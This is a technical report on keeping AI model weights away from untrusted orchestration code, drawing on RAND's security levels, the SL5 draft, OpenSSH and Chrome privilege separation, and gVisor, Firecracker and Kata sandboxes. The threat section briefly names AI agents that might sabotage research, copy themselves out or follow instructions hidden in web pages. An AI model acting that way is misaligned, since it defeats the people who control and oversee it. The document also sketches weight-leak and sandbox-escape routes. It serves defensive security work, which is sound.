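# Sandboxing untrusted orchestration code away from plaintext model weights

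## Which code in an AI stack can read unencrypted weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and the finished model uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has them and knows the model's architecture can run the model without its developer's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4 and estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens once someone has the weights. Developers therefore encrypt weights in storage and on the network. But GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI, compute on plaintext (unencrypted) weights.

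Most of the software around those GPUs is orchestration code, which launches jobs, feeds in data, runs experiments and logs results, but does no arithmetic on weights. Sandboxing that code means confining it so that a flaw or a hidden payload in it cannot expose the weights. Such a design sets a weight boundary between code that can read plaintext weights and code that cannot. A small weight process inside the boundary decrypts the weights, holds them and acts on requests from outside.

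This report's running example is a model with one trillion parameters at one byte each, or 1 TB. RAND noted in 2024 that some frontier models had already reached that size or more. An H100, a common NVIDIA data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone need at least 13 of them. Spread across 16, they would take up 62.5 GB on each. A thief could copy only 500 GB, because models still perform decently with each weight rounded to 4 bits, and RAND advises defenders to assume a theft in that form.

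### Who can read whose memory

A process is a running program with its own memory. The processor's hardware keeps one process from reading another's memory, but any function in any library loaded into a process can read all of that process's memory.

The operating-system kernel isolates processes from one another and can read all of their memory. To open a file, send data over a network or use a GPU, a process makes a system call, a request that passes control to the kernel. Linux has more than 300 kinds of system call, and a bug in the code that handles any of them may give an ordinary process the kernel's privileges. Rented servers often also have a hypervisor beneath the kernel, which divides one computer into virtual machines, each with its own kernel. Without special hardware protection, the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine.

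The GPU driver is privileged software on the host, the computer the GPUs plug into. It allocates GPU memory, sets up the page tables that map each program's addresses to physical memory, and submits work to the GPUs. Much of it runs inside the operating-system kernel.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the weights to stay secret. It includes any component whose failure would let something else read the weights, even if the component never reads them itself. The difficulty is the amount of code involved. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* says leading labs' codebases can run to billions of lines, but the figure links to an article about Google's company-wide repository, so it is an upper limit rather than a measure of any AI stack.

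### One training step

Training begins with a launcher, such as PyTorch's torchrun, which starts one Python process for each GPU. The launcher doesn't need the weights, but it can usually read them. Linux normally lets a parent process attach to its children as a debugger does and read their memory, and the launcher tends to run under the same user account as the job, with access to the same files.

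Each Python process builds a model object, fills it from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights and, in training, of the optimizer's state) and enters the training loop. Each pass through the loop runs the model forward on a batch of data to get predictions and a loss, which measures how wrong they are. It then runs backward to get gradients, which show how the loss responds to each weight, and uses them to update the weights. Code anywhere in the loop can call `model.state_dict()` to get every weight the process holds, but an ordinary loop never needs the values because it only has to request each step and receive the loss.

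All other code in the process can read the weights too. A research script typically imports an experiment tracker, a configuration parser, a plotting library and a progress bar, and each of these imports packages of its own. Python has no access control between modules, so a progress bar can get a list of live objects from the interpreter's garbage collector, find the model and copy its weights, even if the script never passed the model to it.

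The data loader reads text from storage, turns it into tokens (the numbered word fragments that a language model takes as input) and delivers them in batches. PyTorch can run it in the main process or in worker processes. If Linux creates the workers by forking, each one starts with a copy of its parent's memory, including any weights in host memory at that moment. The data loader doesn't need the weights, and it handles more outside material than any other component, so it is a bad place to keep a copy of them.

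For each line of the loop, PyTorch or JAX sends work to the GPU. For most operations, the framework supplies some addresses and picks a GPU kernel, a program that runs on the GPU's cores, such as a matrix multiplication. It needs a weight's address but not its value. The exception is loading, which moves the values themselves. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how serving moves weights from host memory to GPU memory at startup, and a training job that resumes from a checkpoint commonly does the same. Some code on the host therefore handles plaintext weights at least once, unless they stay encrypted until they reach the GPU.

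A model that spans many GPUs needs a communication library, commonly NVIDIA's NCCL. The library combines gradients from different GPUs and, where each GPU stores only a slice of the weights, delivers the missing slices. It has to move those bytes, but they could be encrypted. By default, PyTorch's distributed features send messages unencrypted, have no authorization and accept connections from anywhere, according to *Security*, the security notes for vLLM, a serving engine built on PyTorch. PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* says the features are intended only for internal communication, which leaves network isolation as the only barrier, and that can fail. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in which operators could give a vLLM communication service a private address, but the underlying PyTorch component still listened on every network interface. An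 attacker who sent it malicious serialized data could take control of the server.

The GPU driver manages GPU memory and can map any part of it, although it does not need to read the contents to do its job. RAND reported in 2024 that high-severity flaws in GPU drivers continued to be discovered at a high rate. Jain and colleagues cite an attack called TunnelS, in which a modified driver copies GPU memory out through idle capacity on PCIe, the link between host and GPU, while the model keeps running. The raw copy is easy to interpret because PyTorch and vLLM place weights in large contiguous blocks in a predictable order.

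The GPU is the only component that must have plaintext weights. Its cores read them from GPU memory on every forward pass, and Jain and colleagues consider encrypting that memory too slow. NVIDIA's confidential computing, a hardware mode that blocks access by the host's operating system and administrators, still leaves the weights unencrypted in GPU memory and protects them with access controls.

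A checkpoint writer periodically copies the weights and optimizer state to storage. It must handle every byte, but it could work with ciphertext if something else encrypted the bytes first. RAND warns about old training checkpoints and researchers' temporary copies that people forget and leave unguarded. Loading weights is also risky because some model repositories include code that runs on loading, in the same process that is about to hold the weights. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) identified around 45,000 such repositories in a survey of five hosting platforms.

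### One inference request

Serving code looks better separated from the weights at first. In vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, an API server handles the web connection and turns the text of a user's request into tokens. It passes the request to an engine core, which schedules requests, manages the cache of intermediate results, and dispatches work to GPU workers. Each GPU has one worker process, and only these workers load weights. A server with four GPUs runs six processes, four of them with weights. By the same count, one copy of the 1 TB model on 16 GPUs would need 18 processes, 16 of them with weights.

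vLLM's developers chose this layout for throughput and tidy engineering, and secrecy is not among the reasons they give. In an ordinary deployment the processes on one machine share a user account and an operating-system kernel, so an attacker who takes over the API server has a short way to go. Inside each worker the arrangement from training returns, with the model as an ordinary PyTorch object in a Python process, next to everything that process has imported.

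| Component | Can it read plaintext weights today? | Does its job require that? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launcher | Usually, through child processes or checkpoint files | No |
| Training loop and imported packages | Yes | No, except in research that inspects weights |
| Data loader | Often | No |
| PyTorch or JAX | Yes | At most during loading; after that, addresses are enough |
| Communication library | Yes | No; ciphertext would do |
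| Operating-system kernel, hypervisor | Yes, without confidential computing | No |
| GPU driver | Yes, without confidential computing | No |
| GPU and its GPU kernels | Yes | Yes |
| Checkpoint writer | Yes | No; ciphertext would do |
| API server, engine core | Indirectly, from the same account and machine | No |
| GPU worker | Yes | For loading and running the model, a small part of its code |

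Most of the code in the table can read unencrypted weights but does not need to. A 2024 RAND report similarly concluded that most uses of a model do not require flexible read access to the full weights. The exceptions it named include popular software for debugging and interpretability research, which gives users access to all of the weights.

Code that does not need the plaintext weights can still be hard to separate from code that does. In principle, a training step is a function f(θ, s, d) → (θ′, s′) that takes the weights θ, the rest of the training state s and a batch of data d, and returns new weights and state. Everything that needs θ would go inside f, and the rest would stay outside. But typical training code has no obvious split of this kind because it mixes computation with side effects, according to *Training Witnesses* (2026), a paper on proving to outsiders how a model was trained.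 For example, a loop may print the size of a layer's weights or lower the learning rate when gradients grow, and both operations read values derived from θ. The paper makes the split by exporting the step as a graph of operations.

### The attackers

A state is the most demanding adversary. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) plans for operations comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Such an attacker has zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. RAND expects capable actors to hold several at any time. A component with no publicly known flaws is therefore not necessarily safe. The risk depends on how much code the attacker can reach, or as the security researcher Mark Dowd put it in a talk that RAND quotes, "the attack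 surface is the vulnerability." Zero-days are also getting easier to find. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart reported that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 to find one in the Linux kernel.

An attacker who poisons a software package doesn't need a zero-day. RAND describes how an attacker put a malicious version of torchtriton, a package that PyTorch's preview builds depended on, on the public Python package index. It extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it. An insider, or an outsider with an employee's stolen credentials, starts with a valid account and often with permission to run code next to the weights.

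The newest case is experiment code written by an AI agent. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that might sabotage research or copy itself out as a distinct form of insider threat, although their draft has no measures specific to it yet. Even an agent that isn't hostile may install a poisoned package or follow instructions hidden in a web page, and it can produce code faster than people can review it.

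All these attackers can end up running code in or beside the research process, and a weight boundary addresses that situation. Sandboxing orchestration code does little or nothing against some of the other ways to steal weights among the 38 that RAND lists, such as bribery, armed break-ins and reconstructing a model from its answers.

### Security levels and the SL5 draft standard

RAND's 2024 report introduced the security levels that labs and policymakers now use. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and defines each level by the attacker it should stop. From SL3 upwards, it also recommends several independent security layers, so that one failure does not expose the weights.

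| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Independent layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | – |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | – |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 8 |

At SL3, RAND already asks that any code with access to the weights offer only simple forms of access and use as little outside code as possible. A Python process full of imported packages plainly fails this requirement. The numbers in the table are based on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against everyone, while others thought nothing would much hinder the strongest states. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unattainable. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that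 most frontier labs were between SL2 and SL3. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which describes the group Thiergart co-leads, says that current best practice does not reach SL5.

That group published version 0.1 of its draft standard in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. They describe a network with no connection to the outside world. Within it are Weight Enclaves, isolated subnetworks that hold the protected models and every system that reads them. The draft places training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations) inside these enclaves.

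Software in a Weight Enclave is allowed by exception, meaning that only programs on an approved list can run. To join the list, a program must pass tests that match the threat from states and be cryptographically signed. Code on the GPUs must also be signed. The draft bans interactive coding environments, such as notebooks where a researcher types a line and immediately sees the result. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave the enclave.

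Experiments take place in the wider network, where code that has not passed full human review may run in confined physical or virtual machines with limited privileges. Thiergart and colleagues are thinking mainly of automated research, in which AI models write and execute experiments.

Read strictly, these rules conflict with how labs work. Training belongs inside the Weight Enclave, and researchers change the training loop all the time, so every change would have to wait for tests and a signature. However, the draft lets systems that do not need direct access to the weights stay outside and connect to the Weight Enclave through managed interfaces. A training loop that only orders steps and reads back losses could qualify. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify what its interface would look like, and they list as an open question whether integrity checks on GPU workloads are feasible for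 training, inference and interpretability. Much therefore depends on whether Python-heavy research can practically run outside the weight boundary.

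## How OpenSSH and Chrome separate privileged code from exposed code

OpenSSH, the usual software for logging in to remote Unix and Linux machines, and Google's Chrome browser already have a boundary of this kind. Both process input from strangers while holding things that strangers must not get. Their developers used privilege separation, splitting each program so that the part exposed to attack lacks the rights that would make a break-in valuable. Attackers and researchers have worked on both programs for many years, leaving a good public record of which attacks the splits stopped and which got past them.

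### OpenSSH's monitor and child

The OpenSSH server, sshd, does a few jobs that require the rights of root, the Unix account with full control of the machine. It checks passwords, opens terminals for users, and signs with the host key, a private key that proves to clients that they have reached the right machine. At first, the process that handled a connection kept root's rights throughout, so a bug in the code that parsed network packets could let an attacker take control of the whole machine without logging in.

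*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes OpenSSH's design. For each connection, a privileged process called the monitor starts an unprivileged child. The child makes an empty directory the root of its file system and switches to a user ID that nothing else uses, so it can't open files or attach to other processes. It then handles all the network traffic. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a request over a local socket. Each request contains a length, a one-byte request type and some data.

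The monitor is a finite-state machine, which here means that the requests it accepts depend on how far the login has got:

1. At the start, the child may make only two requests, each of them once. One is for public parameters for the key exchange. The other is for a signature on a hash of everything the client and server have exchanged.
2. After the key exchange, the child may only ask whether a user name is valid.
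3. After that, it may submit passwords, or public keys and signatures, for the monitor to verify.
4. Once the monitor accepts one of these, it takes over the child's session state, waits for the child to exit, and starts a new child with the rights of the logged-in user. The new child can still request a fresh key exchange or a terminal, which the monitor opens and passes over as an open file.

If a request is not on the list for the current stage, the monitor shuts down and the connection ends.

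The signing request is the closest parallel to model weights. Provos and colleagues warn against any request that would export a secret such as a private key, and offer a signature instead. An attacker who controls the child before login can get one signature for that connection but can't take the key.

If third-party libraries are counted, 17,589 lines of code (68%) no longer run with privileges and 8,391 still do. The monitor is only 900 lines. The developers changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. The hardest part was moving the session state in step 4, because the compression library's state depends on all the data it has processed. The developers had to write a special memory allocator so that this state would survive the child's exit.

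The split barely slowed OpenSSH. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, and a 10 MB transfer took 1.994 seconds instead of 1.989. Provos and colleagues say this is because the monitor and child never exchange large amounts of data.

If bugs were spread evenly through the code, about two thirds of them would no longer give an attacker root. The paper also describes five serious flaws in OpenSSH and its libraries, all of which the split would have contained. They include an integer overflow in code that checked packets and a memory error in the zlib compression library, which no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found. Developers discovered some of the five only after building the split. Five examples are not a systematic count, but they suggest that the two-thirds estimate was too low, which makes sense because the child does most of the parsing.

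### Bugs on the privileged side

Privilege separation does not protect against bugs in the code that keeps its privileges. Qualys' *regreSSHion* (2024) describes one such bug, CVE-2024-6387. If a client does not log in within 120 seconds, a timer interrupts sshd, and its handler writes a log message. On most Linux systems, writing that message allocates memory, which is unsafe if the timer interrupted another allocation halfway through. An attacker who timed a connection exactly right could corrupt memory and run code as root. The handler ran in privileged code outside any sandbox, so the attacker did not have to escape one first.

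An attacker needed about 10,000 tries on average, or three to four hours, to hit the right moment once on a 32-bit Debian system. Getting root took six to eight hours on average, because the attacker also had to guess where a system library sat in memory and guessed right half the time. At the time, nobody had demonstrated the attack on a 64-bit system. Mark Dowd, whose remark about attack surfaces RAND quotes, had reported the flaw in 2006. OpenSSH's developers fixed it, but a change to the logging code accidentally removed the fix in October 2020. Qualys called the flaw "one slip-up in an otherwise near-flawless implementation", which is probably fair. But a privileged component has to stay correct through every later change, and this one was then vulnerable for almost four years without anyone reporting it.

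OpenSSH's developers have kept reducing the code an attacker can reach. In *Splitting sshd* (2024), OpenSSH developer Damien Miller set the goal of putting all privileged code and all unprivileged code in completely separate program files. Version 9.8, released that July (OpenSSH, 2024), moved the code that listens for connections into a small program that does not need to handle the SSH protocol. It also removed the option to turn off privilege separation. Version 10.0 (OpenSSH, 2025) moved the login phase into its own program, so the code that users can reach before logging in shares no memory with the code that runs the rest of the connection.

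Some later changes fixed gaps in the boundary itself. On Linux, sshd uses a filter called seccomp to restrict the child's system calls. If the filter failed to start, sshd used to log an error and continue without it. That failure now stops the program, according to *Call for testing*, the announcement for version 10.4. On a few old platforms, one process can't pass an open file to another. The process serving a logged-in user on those platforms had kept root's rights, which users could exploit to get round restrictions, according to the version 10.6 notes (OpenSSH, 2026). Provos and colleagues had written in 2003 that separation would end at login on such systems.

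A flaw from November 2026 is more worrying for anyone designing a weight process, because it involved no memory corruption. *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)* (Markovic, 2026) explains how it worked. Accounts that should never accept a password have an asterisk in place of a password hash. To avoid revealing which accounts exist, sshd hashes any password it receives, even for these accounts. Alpine Linux's C library rejected passwords longer than 256 bytes and returned an asterisk to signal the error. sshd found that the two asterisks matched and let the user in.

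In the 2003 design, the monitor checks passwords. Even a perfect sandbox around the child would not have helped, because the child would only have had to forward a valid request at the right stage for the monitor to return the wrong answer. *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released* (Hansteen, 2026) reproduces an announcement in which the developers place the root cause outside OpenSSH. The trusted computing base includes every library the privileged side calls.

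The first attack that Markovic reports came less than nine hours after publication. OpenSSH's developers had rushed out the fix because they had recently seen AI agents rediscover bugs, sometimes within hours of the first report. Relying on attackers not to find the remaining flaws is therefore becoming a weaker defense.

### Chrome's renderers and browser process

A browser is harder to split than a login server, because web pages contain programs and users expect them to work. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) describes Chrome's original design. Renderers, roughly one for each tab, parse pages, decode images and run JavaScript inside a sandbox. A browser process outside the sandbox holds the cookies and saved passwords and handles files, the network and the screen.

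A renderer that needs one of these has to go through the browser process, which acts as a broker:

- To upload a file, the browser process shows the user a file picker and records which file the user chose. The renderer may upload only that file.
- To load something from the network, the renderer sends an address. The browser process fetches web addresses but refuses most requests for files on the user's disk.
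- To display a page, the renderer draws an image in memory and the browser process copies it to the screen.

The browser process avoids parsing where it can. When it fetches a website's icon, it sends the file to a renderer for decoding and gets back plain pixels, so a malicious icon can attack only the renderer.

Chrome's developers later added a separate GPU process. Renderers send drawing commands to this process, which checks them and any small GPU programs from web pages before calling the GPU driver. Renderers can't call the driver directly, but a command that passes the checks can still trigger a bug in it.

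Barth and colleagues estimated how much the original split would help by taking the flaws that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in the year to July 2008 and working out which part of Chrome each would have been in. Of 54 flaws that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38 (70%) would have been in the sandboxed renderer and 11 in the browser process. The researchers could not classify the other five. Eight of the 11 came from passing unchecked inputs to system calls. More sandboxing would not have prevented those eight, because some part of the browser eventually has to make the calls.

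The 70% is a rough figure because the flaws were in other browsers and were sorted by people who worked on Chrome. The sandbox was meant to protect files on the user's computer and keep out persistent malware, but an attacker who took over a renderer could still obtain every site's cookies and saved passwords. While building Chrome, the developers found a bug in its XML parser that let a malicious page request any address. The browser process blocked requests for local files, as intended, but still fetched pages from other websites, such as a bank's, because it couldn't tell these requests from the ones honest pages routinely make to load material from other sites.

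### Site Isolation

*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Chrome closed most of that gap by allowing each renderer to hold documents from only one website. The work became urgent when researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that exploit how processors run instructions speculatively. With Spectre, JavaScript on a page can read other data in its own process even if the browser has no bugs. Chrome's developers tried to block this inside the process by changing the JavaScript compiler, but some of these changes slowed certain workloads by up to 15%, and new variants of the attack kept appearing. They gave up on that approach and moved the data worth stealing into other processes. The same reasoning counts against any attempt to hide weights from Python code that shares a process with them.

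Site Isolation took almost 450,000 lines of code. It increased Chrome's total memory use by 9–13% and page load time by less than 2.25%. Reis and colleagues found 94 bugs reported between 2014 and 2018 that let one site read another's pages. Site Isolation contains this kind of bug, though it leaves some data unprotected. Chrome received nine reports of such bugs in the six months before launch and two in the six months after, and Site Isolation contained both of the later ones.

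Even when sites run in separate processes, an attacker who controls a renderer can forge a message that requests another site's cookies, so the browser process must check every request against the site it assigned to that renderer. Chrome launched Site Isolation on desktops in July 2018, but according to Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019), it added protection against fully compromised renderers in Chrome 77, more than a year later.

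Attackers can still get out through bugs in the browser process's own logic. In one case, Chrome mishandled an unusual type of address and put an attacker's page in the same process as the victim's. Other bugs exposed data that the design leaves unprotected, such as images from other sites (14 reports), or revealed information through timing (five reports). The remaining route is the operating-system kernel. Reis and colleagues treat attacks on it as out of scope, and Provos and colleagues assume that the system-call interface is secure. A state with several zero-days probably has one for Linux, so a boundary protecting model weights can't rely on that assumption.

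### Would the same split work for weights?

Both splits worked because the privileged side held something small or needed few rights, accepted a limited set of requests, exchanged little data with the exposed side, and could check what it received. OpenSSH meets these conditions better than Chrome. A machine learning stack meets some of them, depending on where the boundary goes.

A common type of SSH host key is 32 bytes long, and the server uses it only for signing, which doesn't change the key. Cryptographers also design signatures so that they don't reveal the key. The example model's weights, by contrast, take up 1 TB, are used in almost every operation, and change at every training step. A weight process can stop an attacker from reading the weights directly, but nothing guarantees that the model's outputs won't reveal information about them.

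The model's size helps the defender in one respect, because a thief needs around 500 GB to get a usable copy of the weights but only 32 bytes to get a host key.

The privileged side must also contain any code that computes on the secret. Even in OpenSSH, a cryptographic library makes up about half of the privileged lines and has more than four times as many lines as the monitor itself. A weight process needs GPU kernels, mathematical libraries and some way to control the GPUs, so it will probably be closer in size to Chrome's browser process, which had about 700,000 lines in 2008, than to OpenSSH's 900-line monitor.

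A training loop could in principle need only three kinds of request to the weight process: load a checkpoint, run one step on a given batch and return the loss, and save a checkpoint. Today it issues individual PyTorch operations, of which there are many hundreds. One of them copies a tensor, an array of numbers such as a layer's weights, from the GPU to ordinary memory. Provos and colleagues warned against this kind of request because it exports the secret. A weight process that accepted arbitrary PyTorch operations would therefore protect very little, but limiting it to the three requests above would rule out most research. Compiled graphs, which describe a whole computation in advance, are an attempt at something in between.

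Converting existing training code will also be harder than converting OpenSSH was. Many of the OpenSSH changes replaced an ordinary function call with a request to the monitor, because the code already had a suitable place to split it. Typical training code doesn't, so Chrome's Site Isolation is probably a better guide to the amount of work.

Ordinary training sends little data across the boundary compared with the size of the weights. If a training batch has four million tokens at four bytes each, 16 MB goes in at each step and a four-byte loss comes out, while the weights take up 1 TB. If code outside the boundary needs the gradients, far more data has to cross. There is one gradient for every weight, so at one byte each they would add 1 TB per step, and they would reveal a lot about the model. Research that inspects a model's internals may also need to send out too much data.

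A login follows a fixed order, so OpenSSH's monitor can treat any unexpected request as an attack and end the connection. Because experiments have no fixed order and researchers often make mistakes, many invalid requests would be innocent, and stopping a large training job at each one would be expensive. The process holding the weights would more likely refuse the request and keep running. That would let an attacker try again, and the 2024 OpenSSH attack depended on thousands of tries.

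A valid request can also be harmful, as with Chrome and the bank's website. If researchers can write their own loss function, one of them can write a function that returns the value of a chosen weight. The weight process would run what looks like a normal training step and return a normal four-byte result. But at four bytes per step, copying 500 GB would take 125 billion steps, or about 4,000 years at one step per second. If each step could return 1 GB of intermediate results, it would take 500 steps, or a little over eight minutes. A strict limit on output size can therefore stop a theft that no check on the form of requests would catch.

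## gVisor, Firecracker and Kata as sandboxes for Python code

Limiting what the weight process returns doesn't help if code outside it can take over the machine and read the weights from memory. That risk depends on what separates the code from the host kernel, the operating-system kernel running on the physical machine. For Python code that needs only a CPU, such as a data loader or an experiment launcher, three widely used options are Google's gVisor, Amazon's Firecracker and Kata Containers, an open-source project that runs containers inside virtual machines.

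Reading a file shows how these sandboxes differ. When a data loader runs `open("batch.txt").read()`, Python makes one system call to open the file and one or more to read it. In an ordinary container, the kind Docker creates by default, the host kernel handles these calls. Linux restricts which files and processes the container can see, and a seccomp filter can block some calls. But all ordinary containers on the machine share the host kernel, which Browserbase's *What is Firecracker* puts at around 30 million lines of code.

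One Linux kernel bug can be enough to defeat a container's protections. In *Dirty Frag*, a write-up of tests on a Linux flaw from May 2026, an unprivileged user in a Docker container became root in under two seconds. A seccomp filter was running, but it allowed the system calls the exploit needed. Another 2026 flaw, Copy Fail, let a program alter the host kernel's in-memory copies of files, which all containers on a machine share. According to E2B's *Not affected by Copy Fail: here's why*, the company's Firecracker sandboxes each have their own kernel and their own in-memory copies.

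### gVisor

gVisor puts a second kernel, called the sentry, between Python and the host kernel. The sentry runs as an ordinary program with few privileges. Its developers wrote it in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. Based on gVisor's introduction for security researchers and gVisor's *Security Model*, the file read works like this:

1. Python makes the call to open the file. By default, gVisor uses a Linux filter to stop the call before the host kernel acts on it, and control passes to the sentry.
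2. The sentry looks up the file in its own tables. It can answer some requests from these alone, such as a program's request for its process ID.
3. For a file on disk, the sentry relies on the gofer, a companion process with slightly more rights that manages the container's files. In current versions the gofer normally gives the sentry open handles that it can use directly, according to Edera, which sells a competing product. Under a stricter setting, the gofer performs every file operation itself.
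4. The sentry makes its own read call to the host kernel and passes the bytes to Python.

When Python code in gVisor reads a file, the host kernel still does the read, but the code can't choose the arguments of the host call. gVisor never passes a system call straight through, so sandboxed code can't use any Linux feature that the sentry, gVisor's user-space kernel, doesn't implement.

To reach the host, an attacker would normally have to take over the sentry and then exploit the host kernel through the few calls the sentry is allowed to make. The sentry and the host kernel share no code, so one bug is unlikely to work on both. However, the sentry's calls carry data that the attacker supplied, and the attacker might be able to exploit a flaw in how the host kernel handles that data without taking over the sentry first.

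The trusted computing base still includes the host kernel, the gofer and the processor. It also includes the container software that starts gVisor, because a flaw in that software could let a container start without the sandbox.

### Firecracker

Firecracker runs each sandbox as a microVM, a virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel (the guest kernel) and very few emulated devices. The Firecracker program is the virtual machine monitor, which runs on the host and imitates the hardware that the guest kernel expects. Amazon built it for its Lambda and Fargate cloud services and wrote it in Rust, another language that prevents most memory errors. Here the file read takes a different route:

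1. Python calls the guest kernel, which is ordinary Linux.
2. If the guest kernel has read the file recently, it returns the copy it kept in memory, and the host plays no part.
3. Otherwise, the guest kernel requests certain blocks from its virtual disk. Control passes to KVM, the part of the host kernel that runs virtual machines, and KVM notifies Firecracker.
4. Firecracker reads those blocks from a host file that holds the whole virtual disk and copies them into the guest's memory. The guest kernel turns them back into the contents of `batch.txt`.

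Firecracker handles only block numbers here, never file names or permissions, so it has little to parse.

Before Firecracker starts, a separate program called the jailer confines its process to a nearly empty root directory, an unprivileged user ID and resource limits, much as OpenSSH's monitor confines its child. Firecracker then adds its own seccomp filter.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) measured how much of the host kernel five sandbox products can reach. Firecracker's filter allowed 55 kinds of host system call and gVisor's allowed 84, while a product built on ordinary containers had no filter by default. When Python loaded two common data libraries, Firecracker made 13 kinds of host system call, gVisor made 41 and the ordinary container made 62.

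These counts favour Firecracker, but they don't measure how complicated each call is. Firecracker uses one of its 55 calls to run the guest through KVM, and that call reaches a lot of code. gVisor's documentation similarly warns that device emulation inside the host kernel can be more complex than a simple system call.

An attacker in a microVM can probably take over the guest kernel, since people keep finding flaws in Linux. From there, the attacker could exploit a flaw in the Firecracker monitor, but would need a second flaw to escape the jailed process. The attacker could also target KVM or the host kernel's networking code directly, where a single flaw can be enough to escape. Firecracker's trusted computing base therefore includes the host kernel and the processor's virtualization features, as well as the monitor and jailer.

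### Kata Containers

Kata runs containers in a virtual machine but accepts the same instructions as ordinary container software, so it is easy to use with Kubernetes, which schedules containers across many machines. The operator chooses which monitor runs the virtual machine. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* describes a service that combines Kata with Cloud Hypervisor, a monitor written in Rust. Kata also supports Firecracker and QEMU, an older and much more general monitor. According to E2B's *Firecracker vs QEMU*, QEMU has nearly two million lines of C, a language without the memory protections of Go or Rust.

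In Kata, a file read starts in the guest kernel. With QEMU or Cloud Hypervisor, Kata normally shares a host directory with the guest through a protocol called virtio-fs. The guest kernel sends a request for a named file to a server program on the host, which opens the file and returns its contents. With Firecracker, Kata uses a virtual disk instead.

The virtio-fs server has to interpret file names that an attacker may have chosen, which is harder than handling block numbers. In September 2026, Docker disclosed a critical flaw in this kind of server in Docker Sandboxes on macOS, a separate product from Kata. Code inside the virtual machine could read or change files on the host with the rights of the monitor's user account, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-77179* (2026). Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.42.0, and The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code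 Read and Modify macOS* (2026) reported no known attacks.

How much an attacker has to break therefore depends on the configuration. Kata with Firecracker is close to Firecracker alone, plus Kata's own software on the host. Kata with QEMU adds a large monitor and usually a file server to the trusted computing base. An attacker who exploits a flaw in either one gains whatever rights the operator left that process.

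### Start-up, memory and system calls

gVisor's main cost is slow system calls. Yedidia, in *Lightweight Fault Isolation*, a set of 2024 Stanford slides, gives rough figures of 10,000 processor cycles for a system call in gVisor and 300 on Linux. Yedidia's own measurement on an ARM cloud server shows a wider gap, 11,937 nanoseconds against 162, or about 74 times as long. Pure computation doesn't slow down in the same way, because it runs directly on the processor. The slides put gVisor's overhead on standard CPU benchmarks near 0%, compared with about 5% for virtualization.

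For a data loader, the overhead depends mostly on how much it reads at a time. Reading the 16 MB training batch from the earlier example in 1 MB pieces takes 16 calls, which would take about 0.2 milliseconds in gVisor by Yedidia's measurements. Reading it in 4 KB pieces takes around 3,900 calls, which would take 47 milliseconds in gVisor and 0.6 milliseconds on Linux. Real file reads take longer because they also move the data, but even 47 milliseconds would rarely delay a large training step, especially since data loaders usually fetch batches in advance.

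Starting Python is a worse case because importing libraries opens many small files. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's test, an ordinary container made about 9,000 system calls each time it loaded the two data libraries. Based on the times Yedidia measured, gVisor would add roughly a tenth of a second to each start. This delay is trivial for a training job that runs for weeks, but it matters more for an agent that starts a new Python process for every small test.

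System calls in a microVM normally stay inside the guest, so they run about as fast as on ordinary Linux until the guest needs a device. The overhead comes from starting a second kernel and keeping it in memory. Google Cloud gives a start time of under 200 milliseconds for gVisor and one to two seconds for its Kata microVMs. Each Kata microVM also takes a fixed 130 MiB of memory and a quarter of a processor core, so 1,000 of them would use 127 GiB and 250 cores before doing any work.

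Firecracker alone is much lighter. SoftwareSeni's *AI Agent Sandboxing Explained* gives a boot time of about 125 milliseconds and under 5 MiB of memory overhead. That overhead includes the monitor but not the guest kernel's memory, so it isn't directly comparable with Google's figure. gVisor has no such fixed allocation and can return unused memory to the host while it runs.

None of these costs would stop a lab from sandboxing its CPU-only code. GPU work in virtual machines has separate costs.

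### Tencent's comparison

Speed matters less if research code breaks in the sandbox. This is most likely with gVisor, because it reimplements Linux and research code uses Linux in unpredictable ways. In April 2026, gVisor's blog published a test by engineers at Tencent, which runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train AI agents that write and run code, using reinforcement learning.

The engineers ran 74,379 coding tasks from ten datasets twice, once in gVisor and once in ordinary containers. The tasks passed their tests 86.78% of the time in ordinary containers and 85.18% in gVisor. After the engineers fixed the problems they found, gVisor's pass rate rose to 86.91%.

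gVisor's final lead comes to about 97 tasks and probably means nothing. On one dataset of 1,632 tasks, gVisor passed three percentage points more than ordinary Linux did, although there is no obvious reason why a reimplementation should run code more correctly than the original. Unreliable tests are a more likely explanation. gVisor still did worse on a few datasets, including one where it failed two of 89 tasks that all passed on Linux.

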